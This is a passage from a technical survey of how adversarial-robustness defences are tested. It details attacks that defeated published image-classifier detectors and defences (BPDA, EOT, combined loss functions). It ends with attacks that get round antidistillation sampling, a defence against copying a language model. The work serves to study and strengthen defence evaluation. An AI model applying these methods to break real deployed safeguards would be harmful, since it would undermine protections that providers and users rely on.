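An attacker without the parameters therefore had to change the image more than twice as much, but nearly all of the extra change was needed to attack an unseen network. The detector added only 4%. Without the undefended comparison, a reader might think the detector caused the whole increase from 2.26 to 5.3.

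A distance of 5.3 is also large for these digits. In discussing another detector, Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice the changes at 3.81. If the threat model requires changes that nobody notices, keeping the parameters secret may give some protection on MNIST, but an undefended network would get about as much.

The designers made no claims for CIFAR-10, and the detector failed there even against attackers who did not know about it. To catch 70% of attacks, it had to flag 40% of natural photographs as well.

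### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

A detector built into the classifier is convenient to attack, because there is only one network to fool. The second neural-network detector, which Gong, Wang and Ku proposed, is a separate network $D$ with a single logit $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it flags an image. On its own, it caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a function with one class more than the classifier's $N$:

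$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N,\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

$Z_F$ stands for the classifier's logits, and the last class is the alarm. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the alarm class has a logit of 15, which is the highest, so $G$ outputs the alarm. If it is −0.5, the alarm class has a logit of 5, and $G$ outputs the classifier's label. This works as long as the classifier's highest logit is positive. The attacker can then treat $G$ as an ordinary network and run the usual attack on it. Any image that $G$ assigns to the target label fools the classifier and passes the detector.

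The formula multiplies by the highest logit to keep the alarm class on the same scale as the others. Using the detector's probability instead would again require finding a suitable $c$. With this formula, every attack on the second detector succeeded, at a mean distance of 2.31.

The same method defeated the third neural-network detector, which reads values from inside the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. This was the largest increase of the three, but people still could not tell the altered photographs from the originals. A percentage increase on its own can therefore make a detector look more useful than it is.

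The blurring defence was simpler to attack. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it, which is equivalent to adding a layer to the front of the network. A zero-knowledge attacker had to make changes three times as large for the attack to still work after blurring, but an attacker who included the extra layer when computing gradients did not need larger changes.

### When the first adaptive attack fails

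One detector uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. It runs the image through the network $L$ times with different random choices and measures how much the output probabilities vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert F_r(x)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $F_r(x)$ is the output of run $r$. If every run gives the same output, $U$ is zero. The detector flags the image if $U$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Its designers hoped that natural images would keep their labels under random changes while adversarial images would often lose theirs. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and found that the detector caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

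The first perfect-knowledge attack reused the combined function, with $U(x)-\tau$ in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60% of the attempts. A tester who stopped there could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most attempts in a perfect-knowledge attack.

The attackers' function $U$ is computed from probabilities, not logits, so no value of $c$ suited it and gradient descent rarely found a successful image. Gradient masking can cause the same failure, but here the cause was the attackers' choice of function.

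They then gave up on reducing $U$ directly. They made $K$ random choices of which units to switch off and kept them fixed, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$. The new loss was the sum of the usual loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If many such networks all give an image the label $t$, the randomised network will very probably do so too, whichever units it switches off. Its outputs then agree, so the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The two perfect-knowledge attacks used the same information about the same detector, so the difference in their success rates is due entirely to the attackers' skill.

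The detector did force the attacker to change the images more. On MNIST, the mean distance from the original images rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people can see the change. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. On MNIST, 90% of the attack images also fooled a network trained on different data, and increasing the distance by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

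Carlini and Wagner regarded this small difference between the two attackers as a success for the defence. An attacker who has all the parameters still doesn't know which units will be off, so they have to make images that work on many networks, much like an attacker with no access to the parameters. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

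### Detectors that depended on the data set

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the later principal components, the patterns that vary least across natural images. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST, found the same large difference, and then looked for its cause.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, and most pixels at the edge are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components are concentrated on these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack slightly changes pixels all over the image, including the border, so it puts weight on these components, which natural digits do not. The detector was picking up these changes to the border, and an attacker who knows this could leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner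 found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

This detector passes a zero-knowledge test on MNIST, but the test does not reveal that the detector is responding to a quirk of the data. The perfect-knowledge attack avoided detection by changing only the earlier components.

Another group had proposed giving the classifier only the first few components, so that an attacker could not use the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to fool kept 25, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the network that kept all 784. But these networks were of a simple type that ignores how pixels are arranged, which made the baseline in the original comparison unusually weak. An undefended convolutional network, the standard type for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than any of them. Adding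 the reduction to a convolutional network gave no extra protection.

Kernel density estimation was a partial exception. This detector compares the values in an image's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if it is far from them. On CIFAR-10 it failed against zero-knowledge attackers, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the photographs they came from. On MNIST it caught the zero-knowledge attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to the search:

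$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

KDE is the detector's estimate of how typical the image is. $\epsilon$ is set so that the penalty disappears once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually flags, and then adjusts it until the detector no longer flags it. Working in two stages lets the attacker use a different $c$ for each.

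The attack succeeded at a mean distance of 3.81, 86% more than for the undefended network, so on this data set the detector still offered some protection against an attacker who knew everything about it. Keeping its parameters secret added no protection, because an attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded at the same distance.

Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness against perfect-knowledge attackers, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. They recommend testing on more than MNIST, since the detector that was most effective on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

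### Attackers of graded strength

Three levels of knowledge are a coarse division, since a limited-knowledge attacker might have half of the training data or almost none. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) varied the amount of training data in smaller steps. They tested nine defences, all from 2018 or later, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. None of their attackers had the defended network's parameters, so all relied on attacks transferred from a substitute network.

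The weakest attacker trains the substitute on the original images and labels, without querying the defended system. This is a zero-knowledge attacker who also lacks the model's parameters. The others replace the original labels with the defended system's answers, so the substitute imitates the system with its defence in place. They then add slightly altered copies of the images, which doubles the set, and label these the same way, for four rounds of training in all. These attackers start with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Those with less data also send fewer queries, so the percentages reflect both the amount of data and the number of queries.

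Mahmood and colleagues call the querying attackers adaptive, but only in the sense that they learn from the system's responses. The procedure was the same for all nine defences.

They report how many percentage points each defence adds to the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. The table below converts some of these figures into the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that failed. The attack is the momentum iterative method, the most effective of the six they tried on the undefended network.

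| Defence | No queries, 100% of data | Queries, 1% | Queries, 25% | Queries, 50% | Queries, 75% | Queries, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 79.3% | 59.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 25.9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 38.1% | 93.3% | 41.4% | 28.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 38.5% | 77.5% | 33.9% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Feature distillation | 39.4% | 75.7% | 45.1% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
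| The Odds are Odd | 61.7% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Buffer zones (strongest version) | 89.2% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

Error-correcting codes, which combine several networks and give each class a code word, show why the steps in between matter. Against the attacker who sent no queries, this defence did 0.3 points worse than no defence. Against the strongest attacker, it did 3 points worse. A tester with only these two results would conclude that it makes little difference. But it did 14 points better than no defence against the attacker with 1% of the data, and 18.3 points worse against the attacker with 25%. Most of the fall came somewhere between 500 and 12,500 images. (The defence used smaller networks than the undefended model, which may explain part of the gap.)

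Neither an attacker's data nor their access to the system fully measures how much they know. Against k-winners-take-all, which changes the network's activation function, an attacker with queries and a quarter of the data did better than one with all of the data and no queries. Against the undefended network, an attacker with queries needed more than three quarters of the data to do better than the one without queries.

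The undefended network's accuracy also fell, from 79.3% to 25.9%, as the querying attacker gained data. It had no defence to learn about, so part of the fall in every row comes from better substitute models. Subtracting the undefended result, as Mahmood and colleagues do, corrects for this, but it can make a defence appear to improve while its accuracy falls, so readers need both figures. The advantage of buffer zones over no defence grew from 20 to 66.7 points as the attacker got stronger, while their accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.6%. Feature distillation, a form of image compression, went from 3.6 points worse than no defence to 13.8 points better, even though its accuracy nearly halved.

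The choice of attack also matters at each level. The attack that Carlini and Wagner used is very effective with full access to a model, but an untargeted version transferred from a substitute network without queries fooled the undefended network on fewer than 8% of images. It probably transfers poorly because it stops as soon as it has fooled the substitute, which leaves little margin for differences between the two networks. Testers who used it at every level would have greatly underestimated attackers without access.

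Against the strongest attacker, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each data set. Only Buffer zones improved it by more than 25 points on both. It runs several classifiers, each of which transforms the image in its own secret way, and rejects the image unless they all give it the same label. This defence lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 17 points.

There are reasons for caution about this result. Mahmood and van Dijk helped design buffer zones, and the attack procedure followed their earlier paper on the defence. The strongest querying attacker also did worse than the one who sent no queries. Since an attacker who can send queries can also choose not to, the defence's robust accuracy against the querying attacker is at most 89.2%, not 92.6%.

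The cause may be how the attack handled rejected images. When the system rejected a query, Mahmood and colleagues dropped that image from the substitute's training data, so a defence that rejects many images leaves the attacker with less to train on. They did this to keep the attack simple, and left open whether using the rejected images would improve it. An attacker could adapt Carlini and Wagner's combined function to use them, by giving the substitute an alarm class and searching for images that avoid it.

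The other successful defence on CIFAR-10, The Odds are Odd, runs a statistical test on noisy copies of the image. It improved accuracy by 31.9 points against the strongest querying attacker, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) had already circumvented it with access to its parameters. It was one of thirteen defences that the study circumvented, all of which had designers who had tried to run adaptive tests. Even a defence that survives the best-informed attacker in a graded test may therefore fail against an attack that the testers did not think of.

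## Defences that had passed an adaptive test and were broken later

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of new defences tested adaptively at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke thirteen defences, most of which had come with an adaptive test. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. But it does mean that when a paper reports an adaptive test, readers still need to know what the attack was and why they should believe it would have worked on a weak defence.

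### Gradient masking in the defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model in its own paper. The other two defences used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and their claims held up.

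Most of the attacks in this section are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

The loss $L$ is high when the classifier does badly on the true label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the limit $\epsilon$. Every step depends on the gradient. Suppose a designer rounds a network's output scores to two decimal places. A tiny change to a pixel now usually leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. Almost all the images that fooled the network before rounding still fool it.

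The table lists the seven methods and their accuracy after the attacks, without any added adversarial training. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | What it does | Obstacle for the attacker | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | No gradient | 0% (CIFAR-10) |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | No gradient, some randomness | 0% (ImageNet) |
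| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from neighbouring ones | No useful gradient | 5% (CIFAR-10) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Randomness | 0% (CIFAR-10) |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Randomness | 0% (ImageNet) |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Gradient vanishes over a long computation | 9% (CIFAR-10) |
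| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Gradient vanishes or explodes | 55% (MNIST) |

Local intrinsic dimensionality, which its designers had not intended as a full defence, failed even the zero-knowledge test. It missed high-confidence adversarial images that an attacker had made to fool the original classifier, without taking the detector into account.

### Getting a usable gradient back

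Several of these defences clean the image with a function $g$ before the classifier $f$ sees it, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. The attacker may be unable to differentiate $g$. But a cleaned image should look much like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can use the approximation

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the real defence on the current image $\hat{x}$, works out which changes to the cleaned image would mislead the classifier, and makes those changes to the uncleaned one. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), because the stand-in for $g$ appears only in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. These gradients are approximate, so each step is slightly wrong and the attack usually needs more steps. When they used the stand-in for the forward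 pass too, some attacks became many times weaker and others stopped working.

If the non-differentiable part of a defence changes its input a lot, the attacker looks for another smooth function that resembles it. A ten-level thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the pixel passes a threshold, and BPDA replaces the jump at threshold $k/l$ with a ramp, $\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$. The designers' own attack on the encoded images left 50% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$, or about 3% of the brightness range, while BPDA left 1% at half that $\epsilon$.

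Randomised defences cause a different problem. Their gradients exist, but the gradient for one random choice may be useless for the next. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the attacker needs an image that works on average over $T$, and can estimate the right direction from a sample:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

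Expectation over transformation (EOT) is closely related to the attack that beat the dropout detector. It draws new transformations at every step. Ten draws per step gave a useful gradient against stochastic activation pruning.

Random resizing and padding kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns. They dismissed a search over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was run.

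An adaptive attack can also fail because it averages the wrong thing. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it by making several adversarial images separately and averaging them. Accuracy was about 57% against this attack, compared with 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending when they computed the gradient at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

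ME-Net, another of the thirteen, drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image. Its designers attacked it using BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random choices, and measured about 35% accuracy. Averaging over 40 random choices at each step of the attack reduced accuracy to 15%.

For vanishing and exploding gradients, the attacker can search over different variables. If $g$ moves every image onto some set of allowed images, the attacker writes $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only allowed images, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$. Attacks only partially broke Defense-GAN because its search for the generator's nearest output is imperfect. Adversarial images exist among the generator's outputs, and a perfect search would leave them unchanged, but the real one disturbs many of them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

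Training against a weak attack can also leave a model less robust than ordinary adversarial training would. The thermometer encoding paper combined the defence with adversarial training, used its own attack to make the training examples, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, whereas adversarial training alone leaves about 50%. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell from 50% to 32%, also below the more than 40% that ordinary adversarial training achieves. In both cases the network had learned to resist an attack that did not find its worst inputs.

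### Two adaptive tests that pursued the wrong goal

Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences with existing techniques. They found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

The Odds are Odd, which resisted most transferred attacks in the graded tests by Mahmood and colleagues, adds random noise $\delta$ to an image and observes what happens to the logits $z$. Its designers expected noise to affect adversarial images more than natural ones. If $y$ is the label the classifier gives, the detector computes for every other class $i$

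$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class. The second term is the label's lead over class $i$ without noise, and the first is minus its average lead with noise, so the sum measures how much of the lead the noise removes.

Ordinary attacks get caught because noise reduces the label's lead more on their images than on natural ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a natural image's label leads by 5 without noise and by 4 with it, a fall of 1. PGD raises the wrong label's score as far as it can, so that label might lead by 30 without noise and 10 with it, a fall of 20. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary, where the wrong label leads by perhaps 0.2. Noise then returns the image to its true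 class, which leads by 4, so the wrong label's lead has fallen by 4.2.

The designers tested the defence against an adaptive attack, adding EOT to PGD so that the wrong label would persist under noise. They claimed that the defence still detected 71.4% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. EOT reduces $s_1$, but PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence, which leaves $s_2$ abnormally large.

The replacement attack picks a natural image $x_t$ from another class and imitates its logits, by minimising

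$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

An altered image $x'$ with the logits of a natural image also has a natural lead. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none, although it flags some natural images by mistake. The designers had chosen a suitable method for handling the randomness but used it to optimise the wrong objective. The detector might do better when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, because small changes to an image rarely make such a classifier reproduce another image's logits.

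Asymmetrical adversarial training looked even stronger, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It pairs an ordinary classifier with one detector $h_i$ for each class. Each detector is adversarially trained to give low scores to images from other classes. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the system rejects the image unless the cat detector scores it above a threshold.

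The designers' attack first made the classifier give a wrong label and then maximised

$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x'),$$

the highest score from any detector other than the true class's. Suppose a picture of a ship now has the label "cat", while the dog detector gives it the highest score. The attack raises the dog score further. But the system consults only the cat detector, which still rejects the picture, and the attack has wasted part of the limited change it may make.

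Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target label $t$ from the start and maximised

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad m_t(x') = z(x')_t-\max_{i\neq t}z(x')_i.$$

The attack optimises against the classifier until the target label leads by a small margin $\kappa$, then against that label's detector. It runs for 100 steps on each of the nine wrong labels and keeps the best result. With thresholds that rejected 5% of natural images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, where the highest-scoring detector decides the label, a similar attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

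They doubt that a better attack would lower these figures much, because using 200 steps and ten random starting points lowered them by only one more percentage point and nothing about the defence suggested gradient masking.

### Designing the attack

No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Still, their case studies and the older guidance suggest an order in which to do the work.

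The attack should start with the complete system, including any preprocessing and detectors, under the stated threat model. One defence compresses images to remove changes to a few pixels. Its designers had made adversarial images for an undefended classifier and checked whether compression repaired them, which is a zero-knowledge test. Every part of the compression is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues put it in front of the network and ran an existing attack on the two together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

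If standard attacks fail, the tester has to find out why, and reading the code often helps more than reading the theory. The code for the defence based on error-correcting codes applied several logarithms and exponentials in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. For k-winners-take-all, plotting the loss around an image showed plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at one point was little help in predicting the loss a short distance away. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points dealt with this, and the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

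A complicated defence may depend on a single part. One classifier in the study added four scores for each class, but three of them hardly differed between classes. Attacking only the fourth reduced accuracy to below 5%.

The attacker next chooses a loss. Maximising a good loss perfectly would guarantee that the attack succeeds. The designers' loss for the second version of asymmetrical adversarial training fails this test, because raising every detector's score by the same amount increases the loss and leaves the label unchanged. Losses with many terms are also risky. Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which proposes a detector, used a loss that combined four terms with only one adjustable weight, and no search was likely to satisfy all four at once. Tramèr and colleagues begin with the simplest loss that might work and add terms only when it fails. Writing a loss for one chosen wrong label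 and trying each label in turn is often easier than writing one for "any wrong label".

Even with a suitable loss, an attack's result depends on its settings. An ensemble of networks trained to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48% after ten steps of PGD. Making the steps three times as large reduced it to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, but further steps made no difference. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack brought it to 0%. The designers had used many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and failed for the same reason.

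Finally, designers have to repeat the adaptive test if they change the defence. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which a developer should use only after making all the decisions about a model. If a designer patches the defence after an attack succeeds and then runs the same attack again, the second run is a static test of the new version.

### Checking an attack that fails

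When a carefully designed attack fails, either the defence works or the attack has a fault. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues recommend making comparisons whose outcome the tester can predict if the attack is working properly.

If doubling the number of steps makes an attack succeed more often, the original run was too short. With full access to a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, but attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. Evaluators should also, at least once, start the search from ten or more random points near the image to check whether the starting point affects the result.

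Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful, and with no limit it should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Even if each pixel can move by only half of the brightness range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, which should have alarmed the defence's designers. They instead cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. After removing the unstable operations and doing some tuning, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy at the much smaller limit of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

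Testers should include some attacks that see only scores or labels, because a black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests gradient masking. Random noise should also do worse than a white-box attack, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. Testers learn less when a gradient-free attack fails against a randomised defence, because existing gradient-free attacks cope badly with randomness. The ME-Net paper reports that its defence survived two gradient-free attacks.

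Transfer attacks provide another check on a white-box attack, which should lower accuracy at least as much as they do. The transferred images should come from a model as similar to the defended one as possible. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, where images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. But surviving transfer attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time.

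The tester can also try the attack on a system it should break, such as the same system with its randomness fixed or its defensive parts removed, a defence that others have already broken, or a model made vulnerable on purpose. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list of checks blindly. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known in 2019, did not pass them all.

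### Detecting failed attacks automatically

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) write in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers had largely ignored this advice because it is hard to apply. Pintor and colleagues turned part of it into six measurements taken automatically while a gradient attack runs.

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
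| Unreliable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the final one does not | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the substitute but not the defended system | A loss or substitute that covers the whole defence |
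| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For the fourth sign, let $\hat{L}^{(j)}$ be the best loss found by step $j$ of $n$, where lower is better for the attacker. The measurement is

$$D(x)=\frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_j \hat{L}^{(j)}-\min_j \hat{L}^{(j)}},$$

and the sign appears if $D(x)\ge 0.01$.

The third fault is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, the attack found a successful image and then discarded it in 23% of cases.

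They repeated the original attacks on seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and at least one sign appeared for every defence. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. No signs appeared for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

They also ran AutoPGD, an off-the-shelf attack that adjusts its own step size, in two versions with different losses. Defensive distillation had 99% accuracy against the first version and 0% against the second. A detector from Turning a Weakness into a Strength had 3% against the first and 68% against the second. A tester who used only one version would have wrongly passed one of these defences.

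The last two repairs in the table still need a person to design a new loss, and finding no signs rules out only known faults. The signs also don't measure how much a fault affects the result. On six newer models, with robust accuracy between 47% and 90%, both versions of AutoPGD failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on how much the images could be changed. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not build the better attacks needed to measure how far off the evaluations are.

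### Planting an example for the attack to find

The advice to attack a deliberately weak model can be hard to follow, because a defence with an unusual design may have no weak version that resembles it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make such a version from almost any image classifier.

For each test image $x$, the tester draws random variations of two kinds. Inner points lie well within the allowed distance, closer than $\xi\epsilon$ for some $\xi$ below 1, and boundary points lie exactly at $\epsilon$. The tester keeps all of the defended network except its last layer, written $f^*$, and trains a new last layer $g$ to give inner points the label 0 and boundary points the label 1. The result is a two-class classifier,

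$$h(x)=g(f^*(x)).$$

The tester skips any image for which $g$ cannot separate the two sets perfectly. For the other images, every boundary point is an adversarial example for $x$, because it is within the limit and has a different label. The tester then runs the original attack on $h$. The test score is the share of these images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.

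The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Earlier researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the other two were new cases. The evaluation of one new case, a training method with a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, scored 0.04 on the test. A bug had let some layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, so the network changed while the attack was searching. Freezing those layers and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

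The other new case was a detector with a claimed accuracy of 99%. Its designers had attacked only the classifier, which amounts to a zero-knowledge test of the detector. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of a natural image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy below 12%.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the tester plants only boundary points that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. In the second version, the attack must therefore find a planted point that the detector flags.

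The test can also mislead if it is too easy or too hard. If the planted points are too easy to find, any attack passes, so the tester compares the attack's score with random guessing over a similar number of tries. For one defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and nothing the researchers tried made the test harder. The evaluation of that defence was one of the two weak ones that the test wrongly passed. If the points are too hard to find, even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

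The other evaluation that wrongly passed the test was for EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision. The attack worked properly, but the designers had set it to move images away from the predicted label instead of the true one. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this error because its artificial classifier always classifies the original image correctly.

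In four cases, the improved attacks that had broken a defence also failed the test, so a better attack might lower that defence's accuracy further.

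## Experiments that change the assumed attacker and keep the defence fixed

A faultless attack can still give a misleading result if the testers assumed an attacker with too few queries, too little data or too narrow a view of the system. Whether the attacker knows about the defence is only one of the assumptions testers make about the attacker. In several studies from 2026, researchers kept a defence fixed, varied the other assumptions and reached different verdicts on it.

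### A defence against copying a model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to a language model usually try to prevent this, because a competitor could copy much of the model's ability without paying to develop it. Some defences alter the teacher's outputs so that people can still use them but a student learns little from them.

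Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined one such defence, antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues had proposed in 2025. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it from a probability distribution $p$. The defence draws it from a different one:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(y) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y)\Big).$$

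The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. $\hat\Delta(y)$ estimates how much a student would suffer from training on token $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this counts. To compute the estimate, the defender uses a small proxy student with parameters $\phi$ and finds $g$, the direction in which its error on the task rises fastest. Then

$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(y) - \log p_{\phi-\epsilon g}(y)}{2\epsilon}.$$

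A token scores highly if moving the proxy in the harmful direction makes it more likely to write that token.

The defence also makes the teacher's answers worse. Libon and colleagues therefore focused on settings where the teacher still solves at least 70% of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At the strongest of these settings, the teacher loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy. The student loses about 40% and ends up worse than if it had never seen the teacher's outputs. These results come from the original test, in which the attacker sent each problem once and trained on whatever came back.

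### Queries, prompts and interface

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by three things. The query budget $Q$ is the number of calls to the teacher, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile $P$ lists what the attacker can send and receive, and what the provider does to the output before the attacker receives it. They do not count work on the attacker's own computers, because the provider has no control over it.

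The experiments used the same models and data as the original test. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The attacker had 5,231 GSM8K problems throughout.

The first attacker had the same budget as in the original test, one query per problem on average, but deleted repetitions from the outputs before training. The defence often makes the teacher produce long runs of a nonsense token, which anyone would notice. With this change alone, the student did better than an untrained one at every setting in the 70% range. Resending some problems after a wrong answer, which meant leaving others out, added little.

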